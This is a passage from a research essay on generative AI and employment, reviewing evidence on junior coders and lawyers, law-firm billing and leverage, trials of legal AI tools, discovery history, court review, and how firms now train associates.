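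The two findings are compatible because an occupation can grow and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. A group of 5.8 million gains 58,000 people in a year if it grows by 1%, and 232,000 if it grows by 4%. Crane and Soto applied the same method to bank tellers, whose numbers held steady after 1980, and found that those numbers would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank jobs.

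The two studies also count different people. Growing at 1% a year, Crane and Soto's whole group would have gained fewer than 200,000 people since ChatGPT's release, less than half the gain Bessen found for developers alone. The surveys are noisy and the adjustments differ, but this suggests that employment in the other coding occupations has fallen. Some workers in those occupations may have become developers, or kept the same job under a new title.

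Crane and Soto's benchmark is the least certain part of their estimate. In the industries with the most coders, growth in coder employment slowed by 6.2 points a year. Their benchmark for those industries slowed by 2.7 points, which leaves 3.5 points specific to coders. But they also report a much larger survey of employers, which they consider a better gauge of employment levels. In that survey, growth in these industries fell by almost 5 points, from 3.8% a year before the pandemic to −1% after ChatGPT. With that survey as the benchmark, the part specific to coders would be between 1 and 2 points. The comparison is rough because the two surveys define the industries slightly differently. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all their results had the same sign as before, but about half were no longer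 statistically significant.

### Young workers on company payrolls

Neither study separates beginners from experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could do so because they had records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Software developers, accountants and paralegals are in the most exposed group, and lawyers are in the next.

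Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Out of every 100 young workers at the start, that leaves 89 in exposed jobs and 110 in the rest:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

This is where the 19% gap comes from. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work, such as warehousing and care, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened over the following year.

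Employment of older workers (aged 35 to 49) in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. This pattern is close to what the third view predicts. It also explains how Bessen's total can rise while new graduates struggle, since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the data.

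The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers in both exposed and less exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Basic pay hardly differed between the two groups of jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in well-paid professions.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to AI rather than working through them with it. The data on use come from Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models. A rise of one standard deviation in handing over tasks (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds. Working through tasks with AI was associated with no clear loss for young workers and a gain of about 2% for workers in their forties.

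The headline figure, for workers aged 22 to 25, is a poor guide to the prospects of new lawyers. A software engineer can start work at 22, but an American lawyer who goes straight from college to law school usually starts at about 25. For workers aged 26 to 30 in the lawyers' exposure group, employment grew about 6 points less than in the least exposed jobs, well under half the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in the same group.

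### Three reasons for caution

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured what AI caused, and they set out three problems with reading their figures that way.

Jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, and graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 18 points less than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to about 9 points, and to 6 in a second sample, where it was no longer statistically significant. But this adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. The paper treats the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

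Employment in more and less exposed jobs had also been diverging before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and many others could not, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment in exposed jobs well below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a return to normal would not explain.

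National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. The two sources are close in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The ADP result is therefore more reliable for the professions discussed here than for young workers in general.

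ADP's clients also tend to be large, and the main analysis follows only firms that stayed in the data throughout. If graduates have moved to start-ups and small firms, the ADP records would show the drop in hiring at larger firms but miss their new jobs.

### Firms that hire someone to install AI

Comparing occupations can't show whether junior jobs disappeared at the firms that use AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used job advertisements to identify those firms. They searched for advertisements that mentioned generative AI, then used a language model to identify the jobs that involved building AI into the firm's own work. They call a person in such a job a "GenAI integrator" and count any firm that advertised for one as an adopter.

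In the study's May 2026 revision, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms had adopted AI by March 2025. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs. The researchers tracked junior and senior staff through LinkedIn profiles. Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 until early 2023, when it began to fall at the adopters. After six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment continued to grow faster at the adopters than elsewhere.

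An adopting firm might have been in trouble for other reasons, which would also have affected its juniors. To allow for this, the researchers also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm at the same time, which cancels out anything that affected both equally. The result was again about 9%. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after a firm's first integrator advertisement and was down 8% after eight quarters.

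The decline in junior employment at firms that adopted AI came mostly from slower hiring. Juniors at these firms were less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere, and slightly more likely to be promoted. The firms also removed tasks that AI can do from their job advertisements for juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable sign that juniors were taking over tasks that seniors used to do. This is evidence, at least up to early 2025, against the hope that AI will let beginners skip routine work and start on more senior work.

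A gap in junior hiring between two groups of firms doesn't show how junior employment changed overall. If the adopters hired 900 fewer juniors and smaller firms hired 900 more, the gap would be wide, but the same number of juniors would have jobs. Staff at many other firms use AI even though the firm hasn't advertised for an integrator. If those firms hire fewer juniors too, the comparison understates AI's effect on junior hiring.

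### What job advertisements ask for

Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. They classed developer jobs as junior if they required three years' experience or less, and senior if they required four or more. In the year after ChatGPT came out, junior advertisements fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. The relative fall was smaller in other computing jobs and absent in mechanical engineering, where AI could do less of the work. The fall was concentrated in large firms and large cities.

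Employers also asked for more experience for the same job titles. This matters for the 15% figure because a firm can turn a junior job into a senior one by changing the experience requirement in the advertisement. Suppose there are 100 advertisements of each kind, and employers raise the requirement in eight of the junior ones from three years to four. That leaves 92 junior advertisements and 108 senior ones, so the ratio of junior to senior falls by about 15%. Someone with two years' experience has a harder time whether junior jobs are cut or reclassified, but reclassifying them would not shrink the profession as a whole.

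The remaining junior advertisements put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but did not ask for skills in building AI systems any more often. That fits the idea that people who check AI's work need judgment more than technical knowledge of AI. It would also fit a weak job market, since earlier research that Westby and colleagues cite found that employers ask for more when they have plenty of applicants.

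The ratio shifted almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, which is puzzling because ChatGPT could then write short pieces of code but could not carry out a project. Either firms reacted to what they expected AI to do soon, or something else was affecting software hiring at the same time.

### France and Canada

Evidence from other countries helps to separate the effects of AI from those of American interest rates and tax law, but so far it is less detailed. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a note from the French finance ministry's economists, concludes that the net effect on jobs is still uncertain, partly because firms have not been using AI for long. The first redundancies that the ministry links to AI were mainly in finance and IT.

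Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France describe a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 staff used generative AI, mostly for support work. Over the next three years, firms expected larger productivity gains, a moderately negative effect on employment and little reduction in their prices. This weakens the hopeful view, which depends on lower prices. But competition may force prices down later, and the forecasts come from firms in every industry, and few of those firms sell legal advice or software.

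Canadian researchers have found little sign that AI is behind young people's difficulties. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* found that Canadian businesses have hired less since ChatGPT came out, both in jobs more exposed to AI and in jobs less exposed to it, and that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in staff numbers. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the decline.

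These results conflict with the American ones less than they appear to. The 15-to-29 age group includes students with summer jobs and people with several years' experience, and the payroll study found a much smaller gap once workers reached their late twenties. A large effect on new graduates in a few professions might not show up in such a broad group. The Bank of Canada found a pattern closer to the American one. Unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than others, while people have left or lost exposed and less exposed jobs at about the same rate. But the Bank measured the change from 2019, so some of it may have come before ChatGPT.

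The weak economy explains part of the trouble in Canada's youth labour market, according to regressions in the report *The Weakest Link*. Youth unemployment reached 14.6% in September 2025 and had fallen to 12.6% by July 2026 (Business Data Lab, 2026). AI improved a great deal over those ten months, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the overall youth rate. But many young Canadians work in shops and restaurants, so that rate is a poor guide to how law or software graduates are faring.

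### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make investment more expensive, and software companies had grown used to low rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly each occupation had reacted to past rate changes, the gap for young workers barely moved, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. This test may miss how software firms reacted in 2022, because its measure comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. In a different test, Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that juniors at adopting firms were more sensitive to unexpected rate changes. The gap has also kept widening since rates began to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

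Overhiring is a better explanation for the slowdown in software as a whole. Companies expanded quickly during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online, and some would have cut back even without AI. Crane and Soto found that by 2025 the industries with the most coders were about as large as their pre-pandemic growth would predict. But overhiring in technology can't explain the whole gap among young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computing occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs stayed at 19 points, and when they left out technology firms it was still about 17. These results are also evidence against attributing the gap to a 2022 change in American tax law that made companies spread the deduction for software development costs over several years.

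Remote work may also have reduced junior hiring. Juniors learn less when their seniors work from home, which gives firms a reason to prefer people who need less teaching. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably after adjusting for remote work. In the payroll data, the link stayed almost as strong after the same adjustment. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, much as Hosseini and Lichtinger did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite evidence that firms with more remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so remote work could explain some of the fall in junior employment at the AI-adopting firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied.

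A general hiring freeze would also hurt the young most, because people who already have jobs can keep them, while graduates need a firm that is hiring. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and thinks AI may be part of the reason. A freeze alone doesn't explain why young people in jobs exposed to AI did worse than other young people, although employers do fill a larger share of those jobs with new graduates.

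### Hiring for the AI that firms expect

Firms may have stopped hiring juniors because of what they thought AI would soon be able to do. A firm might spend $100,000 on recruiting and training a graduate who becomes profitable in the third year. If its managers think AI will do the graduate's work by then, they have a reason not to hire today, even if AI can't yet do any of it. Hosseini and Lichtinger find this plausible because junior hiring fell so soon after ChatGPT came out. Crane and Soto make the same point about coders, and note that slower hiring does not prove that firms have become more productive.

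If managers were wrong to guess that AI would replace beginners, the fall in junior hiring may be temporary, because firms that held off hiring would eventually need people again. But coding agents have become far more capable since 2023, so a guess that was premature at first may have turned out to be right.

The timing Crane and Soto found only partly fits this explanation. The gap between coders and their benchmark did not widen much until mid-2024, which suggests that firms waited to see how the tools developed. But a formal test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto suspect that the test did not separate the effects of the pandemic's end from those of AI's arrival, but their sample is too small to tell.

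### Layoffs and AI

The best-known claims about AI and jobs concern layoffs at technology companies such as Block, Snap and Intuit. A company's announcement is poor evidence that AI caused the cuts, because a chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell investors that AI has made the company efficient, and outsiders can rarely check whether that is true.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on employment. A company that fires experienced staff loses knowledge it needs to use AI well, pays severance, damages morale and may have to rehire. It can usually shrink by the same amount by not replacing people who leave. If 10% of its staff leave each year, it will be 27% smaller after three years.

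American payroll records, LinkedIn profiles and Canadian figures all point to slower hiring rather than layoffs. One exception is a study of unemployment claims in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. AI could therefore be causing some layoffs, but counting layoff announcements that mention AI would not show how many, because the count would include cuts that had other causes. It would also miss jobs that companies stopped advertising.

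### Data that could separate the explanations

The rival explanations lead to different expectations about what will happen next, and about which firms will be affected.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | Junior hiring recovers as borrowing gets cheaper, including at firms that use a lot of AI |
| Pandemic overhiring | The decline stops once firms are back to their earlier size, and firms that never expanded are unaffected |
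| Remote work | Junior hiring recovers where staff return to the office |
| Expectations about AI | Hiring falls before output per person rises, and recovers if it doesn't rise |
| AI doing juniors' work | Hiring falls after teams start using AI, and the teams keep up their output with fewer juniors |

None of the existing data can test all of these explanations. ADP removes firms' names from its records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match them to data on which firms use AI. They compared states instead. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most and by less in the states that use it least. But states that use AI heavily also tend to have many technology companies, so the comparison can't rule out overhiring.

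Ideally, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have monthly records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. They could then see whether graduates were moving to firms outside ADP's data. Separating the effects of AI from the effects of expectations about AI would also require records of how much each team uses AI and how much the team produces. Some companies already have both for their software engineers. Microsoft's researchers, for example, could see which engineers used coding agents and how many changes they merged. If a company also published how many juniors each team hired and how much experience the new hires actually had, outsiders could check whether teams stopped hiring juniors before or after AI had made the teams more productive.

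## How law firms are dividing work between lawyers and AI

Law firms know more than most employers about who does what, because their lawyers record the time they spend on each client's work. Those records can show whether AI is moving work from associates to partners, or out of the firm altogether. Controlled trials of AI on legal tasks also give a rough idea of how much time a firm could save.

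### Trials of AI on legal tasks

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal analysis. In the trial, 59 law students completed realistic assignments with or without GPT-4, and the researchers marked the work without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 were consistently much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. Where AI improved the work, it helped the weakest students most.

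Newer tools also improved quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them. Vincent AI searches legal sources and bases its answers on what it finds, and OpenAI's o1-preview reasons through a problem before answering. In the study, 127 students each completed six assignments, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit (Michigan Law, 2025). They did two without AI and two with each tool. The researchers graded the work on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

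In a trial of AI tools with students, reported by LawNext (2025), quality rose substantially on four of the six assignments and productivity rose by between 50% and 130% on five. At the same quality, a 50% gain cuts a three-hour task to two hours, and a 130% gain cuts it to about 78 minutes. Students using Vincent AI made no more false statements about the law than students working without AI. Two law firms and the universities paid for the trial. The companies behind the tools gave participants free access but did not fund the trial.

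The design of a tool can matter as much as the model behind it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave law students AI summaries of complaints or complaints with the important passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30%, while summaries alone saved no time.

All of these participants were students, so the trials are better evidence about juniors than partners. Schwarcz writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that correcting AI's work has often taken longer than doing the job directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, but he thinks newer tools are changing this.

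LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 real contract-drafting tasks to lawyers and to 13 AI tools, according to LawNext (2025). The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer did so 70% of the time, and the best AI tool 73.3%. In a study of legal research reported by Legal Cheek (2025), AI tools averaged 80% accuracy and lawyers 71%, but the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, especially those that needed judgment or covered several countries' laws.

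Partners used to give juniors first drafts and research, so by late 2025 AI could match much of the work that firms delegated. But even the best tool's draft was unreliable about a quarter of the time, so someone still had to check it, as partners have always checked associates' drafts. These models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

### What halving the hours does to a partner's income

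A 100% gain in productivity, well within the range found in Schwarcz's trial, halves the hours a task takes. Whether a firm wants this reduction depends on how its clients pay.

Suppose a partner has four associates. Each bills 1,900 hours a year at $600 an hour and costs the firm $500,000 in salary and overhead. Together they bring in $4.56 million and cost $2 million, which leaves $2.56 million for the partner. The table shows what happens if AI halves the hours their work takes and the partner finds no new clients.

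| How clients pay | Associates | Fees | Cost of associates | Left for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, before AI | 4 | $4.56m | $2.00m | $2.56m |
| By the hour | 4 | $2.28m | $2.00m | $0.28m |
| By the hour | 2 | $2.28m | $1.00m | $1.28m |
| The old price, now fixed | 2 | $4.56m | $1.00m | $3.56m |
| A fixed price 30% lower | 2 | $3.19m | $1.00m | $2.19m |

If clients pay by the hour, they receive the whole saving and the partner loses almost 90% of the income from these associates. Dismissing two of them recovers only part of the loss. The partner would need to raise the remaining two associates' rate from $600 to about $937 an hour to return to $2.56 million. Alternatively, the partner could keep all four and find twice as much work.

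With a fixed price, the partner gains $1 million a year, the amount the two dismissed associates used to cost, and the client gains nothing. The partner could cut the price by up to 22% and still be no worse off than before AI, but competitors can buy similar tools and undercut that price. If the price fell by half, the partner would be left with $1.28 million, the same as under hourly billing with two associates.

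Partners who bill by the hour therefore have good reason to resist AI unless they have more work than their associates can handle. Associates have reason to resist it too, because firms tend to pay and promote lawyers according to their hours. Dan Mishin runs Manifest OS, a company that builds its own AI-based law firms. In *The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026), he says the company chose not to sell its software to existing firms because so many of them depend on billing more hours.

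So far, most firms have avoided both the large loss and the discount. About 90% of what clients spend on law firms is still billed by the hour, according to a report by Thomson Reuters and Georgetown University that Roberts and Wilkins cite. The legal staffing company Axiom surveyed more than 600 senior legal leaders worldwide. Only 6% of law firms charged less for work done with AI, 34% charged more, and 58% had not cut their rates, according to LSJ Online, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. Axiom competes with law firms for companies' business, so it benefits if clients think firms are overcharging them.

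### Profits, rates and hours

In the first half of 2026, large American law firms' revenue was 12.4% higher than a year earlier and their lawyers worked 4.8% more hours, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026). The figures come from Wells Fargo and cover more than 140 firms. They imply that revenue per hour rose about 7%, so higher prices contributed more to the growth than extra work did. Some of the extra work came from the AI boom, because companies need lawyers' help to build data centres and raise money. Clients also took 5% longer to pay, which may mean that some are struggling with the higher bills or disputing them.

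Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) reports similar results for a different group of firms. Total hours worked rose by 2.7% while average hours per lawyer fell by 0.4%, so the number of lawyers must have grown by about 3%. Hourly rates rose by 7.0% overall and by almost 10% at the Am Law 100, the hundred American firms with the highest revenue. Profits per lawyer at the Am Law 100 have risen by nearly 54% since 2019, as Roberts and Wilkins note.

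Firms are hiring lawyers and charging more for them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fewer professionals are needed. The hopeful view doesn't fit either, because hourly rates have been rising faster than most other prices. Lower prices can explain the growth in demand only if AI has cut the hours spent on each matter by enough to outweigh the higher rates. Wingens's firm says it did this on one project. The industry figures count hours, not matters, so they can't show whether other firms have done the same.

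Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) warned in January that chief lawyers at many companies planned to cut spending and that demand could shrink by the middle of the year. By August, however, Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reported that demand was on course for its strongest year since 2021. Clients' stated plans seem to be a poor guide to what they will spend, which is a reason to be less confident in surveys about what they will do with AI.

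Costs are rising too. Average technology spending per firm rose by nearly 10% in 2025 and lawyers' pay by almost 8%, according to The Law Reporters' *Law Firms Heading For a Downturn?*. Profits still rose by 13%. If demand falls, a firm with high fixed costs loses money quickly and would have a stronger reason to replace associates with AI than it has during a boom.

### Whose hours are growing

Associates' share of the hours worked at US law firms rose in the second quarter of 2026, whereas it should have fallen if AI were already replacing juniors. Associates' hours rose solidly, those of non-equity partners (also called income partners) rose even more, and equity partners' hours slipped. Thomson Reuters found that the ratio of non-equity to equity partners' hours was at its highest since late 2018. Firms are keeping fewer owners and more salaried lawyers below them, which is the traditional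 way to make money from leverage.

Australian firms had the reverse pattern in the first half of the 2025–26 financial year. Junior and mid-level associates worked slightly fewer hours and non-equity partners' productivity fell for the third time in a row, while senior associates and equity partners worked more. In its report on these figures, quoted by LSJ Online, Thomson Reuters suggests that AI now does some of the research, drafting and document review that juniors used to do, and calls the shift "precisely the pattern we would expect".

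Nandan Subramaniam, principal of the Sydney firm Zed Law, says AI could also reduce non-equity partners' hours, because they traditionally checked large amounts of juniors' work and better first drafts need fewer rounds of correction. He says some tasks that took a junior four hours now take less than one. That would be a larger gain than any in the trials, but he doesn't say how much time seniors then spend checking the result.

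The changes in Australia are small and could have causes other than AI, such as a shortage of routine work, which would also reduce junior hours. The American figures are not directly comparable because they group all associates together. Total associate hours could rise even if juniors were losing hours to AI, as long as more senior associates gained more.

Hiring plans suggest that something like this may be happening. LSJ Online cites a report in which 86% of large firms planned to employ more associates by 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes and 37% planned to take on more summer associates (students who work at the firm before graduating). At least half of the firms therefore expected to add associates without enlarging their first-year classes, so they would have to recruit experienced associates from one another.

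Firms still compete hard for the new lawyers they want. At least fifteen of the Am Law 100 pay first-year law students up to $50,000 to do public-interest work for a summer, in return for a promise to join the firm the following year, according to Roberts and Wilkins. This is consistent with firms wanting fewer new lawyers but being choosier about them. The firms could also just have a lot of work.

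Law firms expect slow change. In a survey of large and mid-sized American firms by Citi and the consultancy Hildebrandt, 63% of the large firms expected generative AI to change their leverage to some extent by 2035.

Senior lawyers have a reason to spend more time checking because they can be blamed for errors they miss. According to Gatehouse Chambers, a British immigration tribunal ruled in 2026 that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more to blame than the junior. Slaughter and May describes how the law firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court the same year by relying on an AI system's search results, and then reported itself to its regulator. If senior lawyers take most of the blame, delegating to juniors who use AI saves the seniors less time than the trials suggest.

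### Firms without juniors and clients with their own lawyers

Some firms, such as Pierson Ferdinand, an American firm that opened in 2024, have partners but no associates. Their partners earn money only from their own hours and give up the $2.56 million from leverage in the earlier example, but they don't have to keep four associates busy. AI makes this model more attractive because a partner can get research and first drafts without hiring anyone. The model works only if other firms keep training the lawyers who become partners at these firms.

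Other new firms charge for results. Covenant, which has six lawyers, reviews the agreements that investors sign when they put money into a private fund, and charges about 90% less than the traditional price. Covenant shows that AI can make some legal work far cheaper when a firm has no hourly income to protect. But it has to sell about ten reviews to earn what one used to bring in, so the effect on paid hours depends, as with Wingens's project, on how many of its clients would not have bought a review at the old price.

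The largest firms are trying to get ahead of these rivals. Kirkland & Ellis, which has the highest revenue of any law firm, is reportedly spending around $500 million over three to four years on its own AI. Its 180 technologists are basing the system on how 250 of its lawyers work. The firm pays for this out of its income, so partners accept lower profits now. Few firms could afford to do the same, and the gap may widen between the largest firms and the mid-sized ones, whose hours per lawyer fell in the second quarter.

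Clients are also doing more legal work themselves. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Harbor, 65% of corporate legal departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years, and 85% had staff or committees dedicated to AI. The share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers fell from 58% to 37%. Large companies have also moved some work to firms with lower rates, according to Thomson Reuters.

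For decades, companies have talked about relying less on law firms. Yet most still spent about 60% of their legal budgets on outside providers, mainly law firms, and Wilkins's research found that share remarkably stable. The rising hours in 2026 suggest that law firms have not yet lost much work. If companies keep routine work in-house and send out difficult work, as Wingens expects, law firms could keep growing while needing fewer people for routine tasks.

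### What happened after computers learned to search documents

Lawyers have already seen one large improvement in how they handle documents. For discovery, they used to read through paper files. As companies moved to email and digital files, lawyers could search by keyword, and later they used "technology-assisted review", in which they label a sample of documents and software sorts the rest based on those labels.

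Total costs did not fall. Curl and colleagues cite a survey of Fortune 200 companies in which average spending per company on large lawsuits rose 74%, from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, while consumer prices rose about 25%. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Its members represent the companies that pay to produce these documents, so they had an interest in a high estimate.

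There were far more documents to search. Lawyers could also use discovery as a weapon, by asking for so much that the other side would rather settle or by burying a damaging document among thousands of useless ones. One lawyer even printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them unpleasant to read.

Judges are supposed to limit discovery to what a case justifies, but cheaper searching raises the number of documents that limit allows. Suppose a judge thinks $100,000 is a reasonable amount to spend on reviewing documents. That pays for 100,000 documents at $1 each or a million at 10 cents each, and the client's bill is the same either way. Curl and colleagues caution that there is too little evidence to say how much of the rise in costs digital files caused.

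The effect on jobs is even harder to establish. Bessen observed that paralegal numbers grew while firms were buying this software, so it didn't eliminate the work. But outsourcing companies and specialist discovery firms, which charge less than law firms do for their associates, took on much of the routine review. Lawyers who specialised in document review could have lost income without the total number of legal jobs falling.

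Document review software could find a thousand relevant emails, but a lawyer still had to read them and work out what they meant for the case. Current AI can read them, write a timeline and suggest questions for a witness. The history of discovery is therefore some evidence that lawyers will find more documents to fight over, but weaker evidence that people will still do the reading.

### Whether cheaper drafting makes legal help cheaper

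Curl and colleagues separate what lawyers produce, such as contracts and motions, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute or a completed deal. AI makes the documents cheaper, but licensing rules, opponents who also use AI, and the limited time of judges and others could each keep the outcomes expensive.

Licensing rules do the most harm at the cheaper end of the market. The lawyers in the 2017 survey charged an average of $260 an hour but earned only $25 to $40 an hour once their unpaid work is counted. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that large companies with shared billing, marketing and customer service could offer the same help for $30 to $50 an hour if the rules allowed people other than lawyers to own them.

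Britain has allowed outside investment in law firms for more than a decade, but Roberts and Wilkins see little effect so far on the position of its top firms. This is a reason to doubt that changing the rules is enough. The British rules did, however, allow Avantia, an AI-based law firm founded in 2019, to take outside investment, and the American software company Carta later bought it. Rules on outside investment may matter more now that investors want to fund AI.

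The argument about opponents applies best to disputes in which both sides already have good lawyers. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Schwarcz and his co-authors similarly thought lawyers might put the time AI saves into fighting harder, which would leave litigation no faster or cheaper.

This argument applies less well to people who have no lawyer. Only 6% of defendants respond to debt-collection cases in the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which may let the collector take money from the defendant's wages. A tool that helped defendants respond would let more of them contest their cases, and many would gain from it even if collectors then did more work on each case.

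Such a tool would reduce the unmet need that optimists point to, but it wouldn't necessarily create work for lawyers. A defendant who answers a lawsuit with a charity's free software gets legal help without paying a legal fee. Licensing rules are also most likely to block this kind of help. Corporate clients face fewer legal barriers to using AI, but they also have the best-equipped opponents.

Courts' limited time is the last obstacle, and researchers have started to test whether AI can help. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that lawyers working for the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, or less than five seconds a page for an average file of 55 pages. Of 188 judgments the court had granted, it should have refused 4% because of serious defects, awarded less money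 in 10%, and required the collector to correct errors first in 32%.

One research tool uses AI to check each legal requirement and shows the reviewer the passage that supports its answer. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it. The students had more time than court staff do, so the gain in a real court might differ.

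A reviewer who needs 26% less time per case can handle about 35% more cases. If debt collectors use AI to file 35% more lawsuits, the court will be as busy as before, although it may make fewer mistakes. Worledge and colleagues think AI could well lead to more filings.

AI has helped judges in Pakistan resolve more cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training designed for it, the second received the assistant and general training on technology, and the third received only the general training. Courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year in districts with a typical share of judges from the first group. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that decisions did not get worse.

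A 6.3% increase is useful but small compared with the gains in trials on single tasks, just as software releases have grown far less than lines of code. Judges still have to hold hearings and listen to witnesses. Contract work will be limited in the same way, because somebody at the client has to understand what the company is agreeing to.

Hardly any studies have measured whether legal AI leaves people better off. *AI and justice* (2026), a Nuffield Foundation review of how researchers evaluate legal AI, found no study of what happened to a person whose case had gone through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system. Most evaluations measure speed and task performance.

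### How firms train juniors now

If AI does much of the work that juniors used to learn from, firms have to teach them some other way. Ropes & Gray, a large American firm, lets first-year associates count up to 400 hours of learning and experimenting with AI towards the 1,900 they are expected to bill. At $600 an hour, 400 hours of client work would be worth $240,000, though the real cost to the firm is lower if AI has left juniors without enough work to fill those hours.

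That time mostly teaches people to use AI. Roberts and Wilkins argue that this is the easier half of what a lawyer needs to learn, because a motivated person can learn to direct AI in months but takes years to develop legal judgment. They also expect the need for judgment to grow. Anyone can look up a citation to check that it exists, but a contract clause that is slightly wrong for a particular deal looks normal to a beginner.

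There is good evidence that training in how to use AI works, at least for people who already know the law. Special training made the Pakistani judges use their assistant four times as much as judges who had only general training. It also led them to ask for help with summarising and improving text, and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial that tested whether AI harms legal reasoning. About 100 law students, all past their first year, worked on a problem in an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, gives the details:

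1. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo explaining the rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Everyone answered six questions about the rule, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's situation, without AI but with their own first memo.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

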